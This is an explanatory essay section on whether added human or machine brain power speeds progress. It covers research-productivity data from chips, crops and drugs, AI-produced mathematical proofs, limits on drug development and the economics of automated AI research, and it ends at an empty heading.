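In his essay, Bostrom proposed raising human brain power as well as building machines. The strongest argument for raising it is that a small rise in the average would greatly increase the share of people with very high ability. If test scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, about 0.13 per cent of people score above 145. Raising everyone's score by 3 points would nearly double that share. If exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say of some fields, a small average gain could have a large effect on invention.

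Some gains of this size have already happened. James Feyrer and colleagues estimated that adding iodine to salt in the United States in the 1920s raised IQ scores by about 15 points among the quarter of the population that was most deficient. But this works only where people lack iodine, so the gain can't be repeated once they have enough.

Genetic selection would have no such limit in theory. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11 IQ points if geneticists could predict much of the inherited variation. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors then available. Parents would also have to use IVF, and few do. Stimulant drugs would act sooner, but they have produced only small improvements in healthy, rested adults.

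Even a successful programme would raise $L$ only once, so according to the equation it would raise the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. It would also be slow, since a child born in 2027 would start research around 2052. If machines matched human researchers in 2030 and their total effort then doubled each year, that effort would have grown about four million-fold by 2052. If machines never match human researchers, enhancement becomes more valuable, because slower population growth will leave fewer other ways to increase research effort.

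## The growing research effort behind Moore's law

Population is a crude measure of research effort, since most people never invent anything. The computer chip industry has better data on both its research spending and its progress. Its progress follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Economists express this as steady growth of 35 per cent a year. (That is the continuously compounded rate. From one year to the next the number rises by 41 per cent.)

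Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared this growth with the research behind it. The industry needed more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep density growing at the same rate. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the effort spent on it:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of chip density}}{\text{research effort}}$$

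Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it every ten years. The economists assumed a constant growth rate of 35 per cent a year. If Moore's law has slowed, productivity has fallen even further.

### What counts as effort

The figure of 18 is based on research spending rather than a head count. In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. If such a graduate earns $100,000, a firm that spends $10 million on research counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs only 40 and spends the rest of the money on machines.

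Dividing research spending by a wage stops ordinary pay rises from counting as extra research. It also gives less weight to weaker researchers if firms pay them less.

The estimated growth in research effort depends on which spending is counted, because many chip firms also make other products. When the team weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose only 8-fold, compared with 26-fold on a broader measure. Intel's effort alone rose 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

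### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold |
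| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

For heart disease, effort is the number of scientific publications and progress is years of life saved. For the whole economy, progress is the growth in output that extra labour and equipment don't explain. On that measure, the United States has had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady. The effort figure is rough because it includes spending on software, music and films and leaves out research done abroad.

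There are exceptions to the decline. Research productivity in cotton rose slightly if crop protection is included, and in cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

### More thinking, smaller returns

These results support Bostrom's claim in one way, because the industry kept up its pace only by putting in far more effort. A version of the idea production function gives a sense of how much the extra effort mattered. Bloom and colleagues write the growth rate as

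$$g = \alpha S A^{-\beta},$$

where $S$ is research effort, $A$ is chip density, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For chips, $\beta$ is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so each doubling of density lowers research productivity by about 13 per cent. If effort stays constant and growth starts at $g_0$, density after $t$ years has multiplied by

$$(1+\beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}.$$

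If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become about 1,000 times denser by 2014 (10 doublings), instead of about 3 million times (21 or 22 doublings).

This calculation assumes, as the equation does, that doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The chip data can't show whether this is true, because growth hardly changed while effort rose. Chip makers treated the next doubling as a target and may have spent whatever was needed to reach it, so spending may have risen partly in response to harder problems and growing demand for chips.

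The same results weaken the case for expecting much from additional brain power, since by 2014 a given percentage gain took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Brain power could still be the rate-limiting factor, because in the equation 1 per cent more effort speeds up progress by 1 per cent, however low research productivity has fallen. But a 1 per cent increase now requires adding much more effort than it did in 1971.

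Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a much bigger step than the first doubling, so it isn't surprising that more people are needed. Each unit of effort added about 170,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Percentages still seem the better measure of benefit, because one more transistor is worth much less on a chip that already has billions.

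### What a tenfold increase would yield

If research effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there, progress is ten times as fast at first and returns to its old rate once $A^\beta$ has risen tenfold. The table applies this to chips and to the US economy, where $\beta$ is 3.4 and technology improves by about 1.5 per cent a year.

| | Chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate before the increase | 35% a year | 1.5% a year |
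| Growth rate just after it | 350% a year | 15% a year |
| Time until growth returns to the old rate | 13 years | 18 years |
| Total improvement by then | 100,000 times | 2 times |
| Improvement in the same time without the increase | 25 times | 1.2 times |

The density of transistors on chips would at first double about every two and a half months. It would double 17 times in 13 years, compared with fewer than 5 times if research effort had stayed at its old level. Physical limits would stop this long before the 17th doubling, since shrinking alone would by then put transistors that are now about 50 nanometres apart closer together than neighbouring atoms.

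The economy gains much less from the same increase because its $\beta$ is much higher. Of Bloom and colleagues' main cases, chips have the fastest growth in research effort relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their research productivity therefore falls quickly, even though their $\beta$ is the lowest of the cases in which research productivity declines.

To keep chip density growing at 350 per cent a year, effort would have to double every year instead of every ten years. No human workforce can grow that fast for long. Duplicated work would also reduce the initial speed-up. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, ten times the effort would make progress only 5.6 times as fast at first.

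### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for falling research productivity is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that researchers respond by training longer and specialising more, so they have to work in larger teams. The microprocessor is one of his examples. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person who knew how.

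Jones tested the account on American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which he interprets as specialisation increasing by about 6 per cent a decade. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. This result is less reliable, because he could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they weren't a random sample.

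Fields with more accumulated knowledge also had larger teams. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, and patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. But inventors in almost every field got their first patent at about age 29. Jones argues that few people would choose a field that required many more years of study for the same expected income, so inventors in fields with more to learn study a narrower part of the subject instead.

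The trends he measured look too small to explain most of the fall in research productivity. If 2.33 inventors in 1999 did what 1.73 did in 1975, output per inventor fell by about a quarter in 24 years. At its average rate of decline, research productivity in the US economy would fall by about 70 per cent in the same time. Narrow training could also reduce research productivity in ways that team size doesn't measure. For example, nobody may think of some ideas because no one person knows both of the subjects they combine.

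Much of this burden would not apply to machines. Jones starts from the fact that people are born knowing little and find it hard to pass knowledge to one another. But a company can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned, and one model can cover both chip architecture and circuit layout. It would still lack knowledge that chip makers keep secret or engineers have never written down. If discoveries are also getting harder because people made the easy ones first, even a machine trained on everything written would face the same harder problems. Jones allows that both processes may be at work, and in his model they affect growth in much the same way.

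### Weaker researchers or weaker growth

Another possibility is that research expanded so much that it had to take in less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labour force in research tripled. They inferred ability from earnings. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the fall to the expansion of college education.

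Dividing by a wage was supposed to correct for this. But if the average graduate has also become less able, the wage is lower than it would be for graduates of constant ability, so dividing by it exaggerates the rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged a problem of this kind and got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead.

Patent citations offer some evidence of a decline in ability. In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu report that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They say that differences in experience, or the burden of knowledge, could explain part of the gap.

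Halving researchers' average ability would account for a factor of two. Research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s, so most of the decline would remain unexplained. But the part due to ability should stop once the share of people in research stops rising. Allowing for this, Ekerdt and Wu predict long-run growth 1.85 times as high as in models in which the whole decline is permanent. Average ability also wouldn't fall as machine researchers were added, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. Past experience with human researchers may therefore understate what additional machine researchers could do.

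Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that research is yielding fewer ideas. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input increased. (Jones cites older studies that found the opposite.) The link between a firm's patents and its labour productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents did not account for declined. Something other than a shortage of ideas may therefore be slowing firms down.

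EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, adding a huge number of artificial researchers is the obvious remedy. If the constraint is elsewhere, those researchers would produce more patents without much more growth.

Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since a firm can divide one invention among several patents or file them to block competitors. Their steady link with productivity is some reassurance that they haven't become worthless. The dispute hardly matters for chips, though, because transistor density measures technical progress directly. Sustaining its rise took 18 times the effort, whether or not the firms that achieved it grew.

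### Paying for equipment and experiments

The measure of effort has a more basic problem as a test of Bostrom's claim, because it counts money spent on equipment and materials as if it all paid for thinking. Bloom and colleagues had good reason to do this, since they wanted to know how much research of any kind steady growth requires. But an 18-fold rise in effort by this measure isn't necessarily an 18-fold rise in brain power.

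The calculation for a tenfold increase has the same problem, because it multiplies the equipment by ten along with the researchers. Suppose that half of the spending goes on thinking and half on equipment and experiments (an invented split), and that only the thinking increases tenfold. If thought can fully replace equipment, effort rises 5.5-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, effort rises 3.2-fold, and the eventual gain in chip density falls from 100,000 times to about 300 times. If the two are needed in fixed proportions, effort doesn't rise at all, because the extra researchers have no additional test chips to work with.

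## Mathematics and drug development when thinking becomes cheap

Cheap machine thinking should speed up mathematics far more than drug development. A mathematician needs little besides time to think and other people's papers, so the share of time spent thinking in the speed-up formula is close to 1. That share is much lower in medicine, because drug developers also have to wait while cells grow, animals age and patients get better or worse.

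### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has catalogued 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 of the open problems. Bloom chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

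Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247, in about 15 hours each. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

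Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved three more.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the money went on failed attempts. The first run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried them, but solved none of the other 63 in 172 attempts, so repeating the attempts did little to solve the harder ones.

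The scores also understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original proof cited.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with any budget, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

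### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had been publishing solutions to open problems for some months. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten from August. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from a model it had not made public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

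One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and may be the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might be. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain basic kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. A third contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems.

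OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved only 9 per cent of them. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each solved problem cost about 11 times as much, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000, which is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

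Some of these results directly support Bostrom's claim, because the ideas had existed for years and nobody had worked them through. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said people had toyed with many of the ideas in the 7/8 result but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or "mental capacity" to combine them. In late October OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s.

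### Which results have been checked

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. The table shows the situation in late November 2026.

| Result | Formal check | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | All passed a Lean checker | What mathematicians will learn from them |
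| OpenAI's 372 problems | Lean proofs for about 42% | Most of the rest |
| No zeta zeros above 7/8 | Lean proof, which an outsider re-ran | Little |
| Navier–Stokes (equations of fluid flow) | Lean proof | The written paper, which differs from it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Lean proof, which five physicists accepted | Whether it answers the official question |
| Full Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof, which two groups confirmed | A version that people can read |

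None of these results seems to have been through a journal's refereeing yet, which can take more than a year for a long proof.

At the release, 127 of the 372 problems had Lean proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Four days later, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 per cent, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the same figure. The manuscripts without Lean proofs are the main worry. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a sign error in one also invalidated the two that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

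Even a correct Lean proof may prove the wrong statement. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. The Yang–Mills result is more doubtful. The five physicists compared its Lean code with the problem and were satisfied. But *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, quotes a passage in the official problem that rules out this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. The post argues that OpenAI has not established them, which would mean that the proof is valid but solves an easier problem.

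The best-verified result concerns the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had produced with Claude in about six weeks. The next day two groups of specialists in Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, which runs to some 17 million lines of Lean code. They had confirmed that the code proves the original hypothesis and relies on no unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Before it awards its million-dollar prize for a proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

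AI is also making proofs faster to check, because translating them into Lean is mostly thinking. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, but could do it in 30 hours by November. Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, which is tens of thousands of pages long, and says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor, but they show that human referees miss errors too.

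### Choosing problems and understanding the answers

Understanding proofs has not become easier in the same way as producing them. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career, could not make sense of much of the manuscript on it. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of his own proof. In June, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had pictured people keeping the creative parts of mathematics while AI did most of the technical work (Willison, 2026). But Alpöge says that Claude far surpassed him in the last stages of the research.

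How much this matters depends on whether a machine or a person does the next piece of work. A machine can use a theorem that nobody has understood, and four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the 7/8 result. People learn less from an answer alone, because a good proof often includes a method that works on other problems. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies were closing off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Over 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

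Someone also has to decide which problems are worth solving. Bloom knew the field well enough to pick 68 good ones, and Astra's two solutions are interesting partly because he chose the problems. Some of OpenAI's 372 questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who advises OpenAI, says that people eventually judge a problem by the new avenues it opens, which could take years to become clear.

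A shortage of brain power was the main limit on finding proofs in mathematics, and machines have relieved much of it. Too few people are now available to read the proofs, so brain power still limits the subject, but at a later stage. The effect on the rest of civilisation has been small so far. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the 7/8 result, and Witten expects physicists to carry on as before after the Yang–Mills proof.

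### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that affects the target, improve it, and test its safety in animals. In phase I trials, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase II they look for signs that it helps patients, and in phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

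Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical figures in 2010, largely from the records of big companies.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that affects the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Turning it into a promising candidate | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving the candidate | 2.0 | 85% |
| Safety tests in animals | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% |
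| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% |
| Whole process | 13.5 | 4% |

A newer analysis, published by the American trade group BIO in 2021, found that only 7.9 per cent of drugs entering phase I eventually won approval, compared with 12 per cent in the table. The approved drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from phase I to approval.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including 7 for trials and review. If AI made everything before the trials instantaneous, development would be 12/7, or about 1.7, times as fast. Paul's figures also give 1.7, since 8 of the 13.5 years come after the animal tests. With BIO's 10.5 years, the speed-up is only 1.5. All these figures overstate what AI could achieve, because the years before the trials include a lot of laboratory work that thinking alone can't do.

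But the formula measures how long one drug takes to develop. Companies can develop many drugs at the same time, so the number that reach patients each year depends more on how often candidates fail and how much each failure costs.

### Better tools, fewer drugs per dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. It had fallen about 80-fold in all. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with the name spelled backwards. (Bloom and colleagues found a smaller fall for drugs, partly because they began in 1970 and divided spending by wages.)

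The decline is surprising because the tools were improving. By Scannell's account, a chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year as one in 1980. DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. If producing and testing candidates had been the main limit, drug discovery should have become much cheaper.

Scannell's team suggested several causes for the decline. New drugs have to compete with a growing catalogue of good older ones, many of them now cheap generics. Regulators have raised their safety standards after each scandal. Companies also spent too freely and relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target. The decline stopped around 2010, and in 2020 Scannell and other colleagues described a modest recovery, which they attributed partly to better information about which targets matter in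 human disease.

In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley offered a more general explanation. They treated each laboratory or animal test as an imperfect prediction of how a drug will work in patients. They measured the test's accuracy, which they called predictive validity, as a correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. In their model, raising $\rho$ by 0.1 could help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

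A simplified version shows why. If a company tests $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the best score, its expected quality in patients is

$$Q = \rho\, m(N),$$

where $m(N)$ is the expected top score among $N$ candidates. Both $Q$ and $m$ are in standard deviations above the average candidate. The top score rises very slowly with $N$, from 3.24 for a thousand candidates to 3.85 for ten thousand.

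| Candidates tested | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the drug as much as testing about 22,000 candidates instead of 1,000. With a very bad test, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the drug as much as testing roughly ten billion candidates instead of 1,000.

Scannell and Bosley also think that good tests tend to fall out of use. If an animal test predicts human results well, companies use it to find effective drugs, and the disease then needs less research. Researchers are left with diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the tests are poor. So an AI could make a large difference if it found better targets or better tests, but would repeat what the industry has already tried if it only designed more molecules.

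### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is probably the best-known drug for which AI contributed to both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In 2019 Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK, already known from cancer research, as a possible target. A second AI system proposed molecules to block it. The company chose its candidate in early 2021, after about 18 months. By Paul's figures, those steps usually take four and a half years.

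The remaining steps went at closer to the normal pace. Insilico gave a tiny dose to the first volunteers in November 2021, began phase I in early 2022, and started a phase II trial in China in 2023. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than four years after the company chose the molecule. If every later stage takes as long as in Paul's table, the whole process will take 10.5 years instead of 13.5, making it 1.3 times as fast.

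In the trial, 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects occurred in 72 to 83 per cent of patients on the drug and 71 per cent on the placebo, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo.

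A gain is encouraging, because existing drugs mostly just slow the decline. But the groups were small. The difference between them was 119 millilitres, and combining the published margins of error gives a 95 per cent interval of about −10 to 250, so chance could still explain it. Nintedanib, which became a standard treatment, went through year-long trials with over 1,000 patients. Rentosertib's result shows that AI can help produce a plausible drug quickly, but not yet that the drug works. AI also didn't shorten the time it takes for patients' lungs to change.

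Other AI-designed drugs have a similar record so far. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of molecules that AI had helped discover. Between 80 and 90 per cent had succeeded in phase I, well above the usual rate, but only four out of ten had succeeded in phase II, which is about normal. The samples are small, but they suggest that AI became good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties before it became good at choosing what they should do.

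### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. His company sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction, but he takes the objections seriously. He borrows an idea from economics and asks how much a little more intelligence adds when other things are scarce. He lists five limits, which the table applies to mathematics and drug development.

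| Limit | Mathematics | Drug development |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Hours or days of computing | Months or years for cells, animals and patients to respond |
| Need for data | Little beyond existing papers | Results from patients |
| Intrinsic complexity | No general method exists for some questions | Thousands of processes in the body interact |
| Constraints from humans | Readers, referees and prize rules | Consent, recruitment, ethics committees and regulators |
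| Physical laws | Energy needed for computing | The same, plus the speed of chemical reactions |

Amodei replies that most of these limits weaken over time, as intelligence makes it possible to work around slow experiments. He points out that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that the same few scientists often make several of them. He takes this as evidence that talent is scarce. Clinical trials are slow, he argues, largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect any benefit.

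### Better drugs need smaller trials

The statistics support this last point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect by the usual standard, a trial needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

patients in each group, where $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with $d = 0.2$ needs 400 patients per group. A drug four times as strong needs only 25. If rentosertib's true effect is as large as the one in the 2025 trial, fewer than 40 patients per group would be enough to confirm it, while half that effect would take about 150.

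The Covid-19 vaccines are Amodei's best example. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. The vaccine's effect was so large that it was clear after only 196 infections among the 30,000 participants in the phase III trial, 185 of them in the placebo group. Faster thinking would have saved almost no time, since the design took two days out of eleven months. Development was quicker than usual because companies ran stages in parallel, governments paid for factories in advance, and cases accumulated quickly during the epidemic. The vaccine also drew on many years of earlier laboratory work.

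Even a strong drug may need a large or long trial. If a side effect occurs in one person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people for a 95 per cent chance that it appears at least once. A drug that prevents dementia over ten years may take most of those ten years to test, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Finding such a sign would raise $\rho$, and better thinking might make that possible.

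Reducing failures is the most promising route, as Paul's costs show. Companies spent about $873 million per approved drug, counting failures but not the cost of tying up the money. If all the work before the trials became free, the figure would fall to about $592 million. Doubling phase II's success rate from 34 to 68 per cent, with nothing else changed, would save slightly more, bringing the figure down to about $576 million. If AI did both, the cost would be about $436 million, half the original.

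Companies can already raise the success rate by choosing drug targets that human genetics links to the disease. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs with such targets were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to approval. Some people are born with a more or less active version of a target, and their health partly shows what a drug that changes its activity would do. Clever analysis of genetic data can therefore prevent some failed trials, much as Einstein could check his theory against Mercury's orbit without waiting for the eclipse. But researchers first had to collect DNA and medical records from hundreds of thousands of people.

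The drug case therefore supports a weaker version of Amodei's reply. Better thinking can replace some experiments, so the 1.7-fold limit on the speedup isn't fixed. If AI eliminated the work before the trials and stronger drugs also halved the 8 years of trials and review, development would be 3.4 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would mean finishing in 16 months, about as long as phase I alone takes. Amodei's tenfold figure is for biology as a whole, where many projects run in parallel, so the number and quality of new drugs could come closer to a tenfold improvement than the speed of developing any one drug. But researchers need results from patients to learn which laboratory tests predict what happens in patients, and for slow diseases those results will take years.

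## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and drug development. It needs no patients, but researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips and time. The resulting models can also help with later research, so better models could speed up the development of still better ones, and copies of them would act as added researchers. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

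### The loop and its inputs

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into steps. People and models search for better training methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train. (The training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.) A company can then train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model does more of the searching.

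Good's explosion doesn't follow automatically, because new methods may get harder to find, or one of the loop's inputs may run short:

- Cognitive labour comes from people and increasingly from models. Running the models takes inference compute ("compute" is the field's word for computing power).
- Experimental compute is for testing ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.
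- Training compute is for the final run that produces a new model.
- Data includes text, and also the practice tasks on which companies train models after they have learned from text.

Spending gives a rough idea of which input matters most. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending equals the chemists' control factor for its effect on research effort. Researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, according to a 2024 estimate. So 1 per cent more brain power would have raised research effort by only about a third of a per cent, and brain power was probably not the chief rate-limiting factor in AI research. But this calculation applies only to small changes, and automation could multiply cognitive labour many times.

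### A hundred times more labour on the same chips

For large changes, economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is effective research effort, $K$ is research compute, $L$ is cognitive labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. Suppose that the weights are equal, that $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, and that labour then rises to 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, and

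$$F = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 2.$$

If σ is 2, the inner exponent is ½ and the outer one is 2, so

$$F = (0.5 + 0.5\times 10)^2 \approx 30.$$

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law when half the time is spent thinking, so extra labour can at most double research effort. With σ = 2 there is no ceiling, because clever researchers can replace big experiments with small, carefully chosen ones.

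### Evidence from four AI companies

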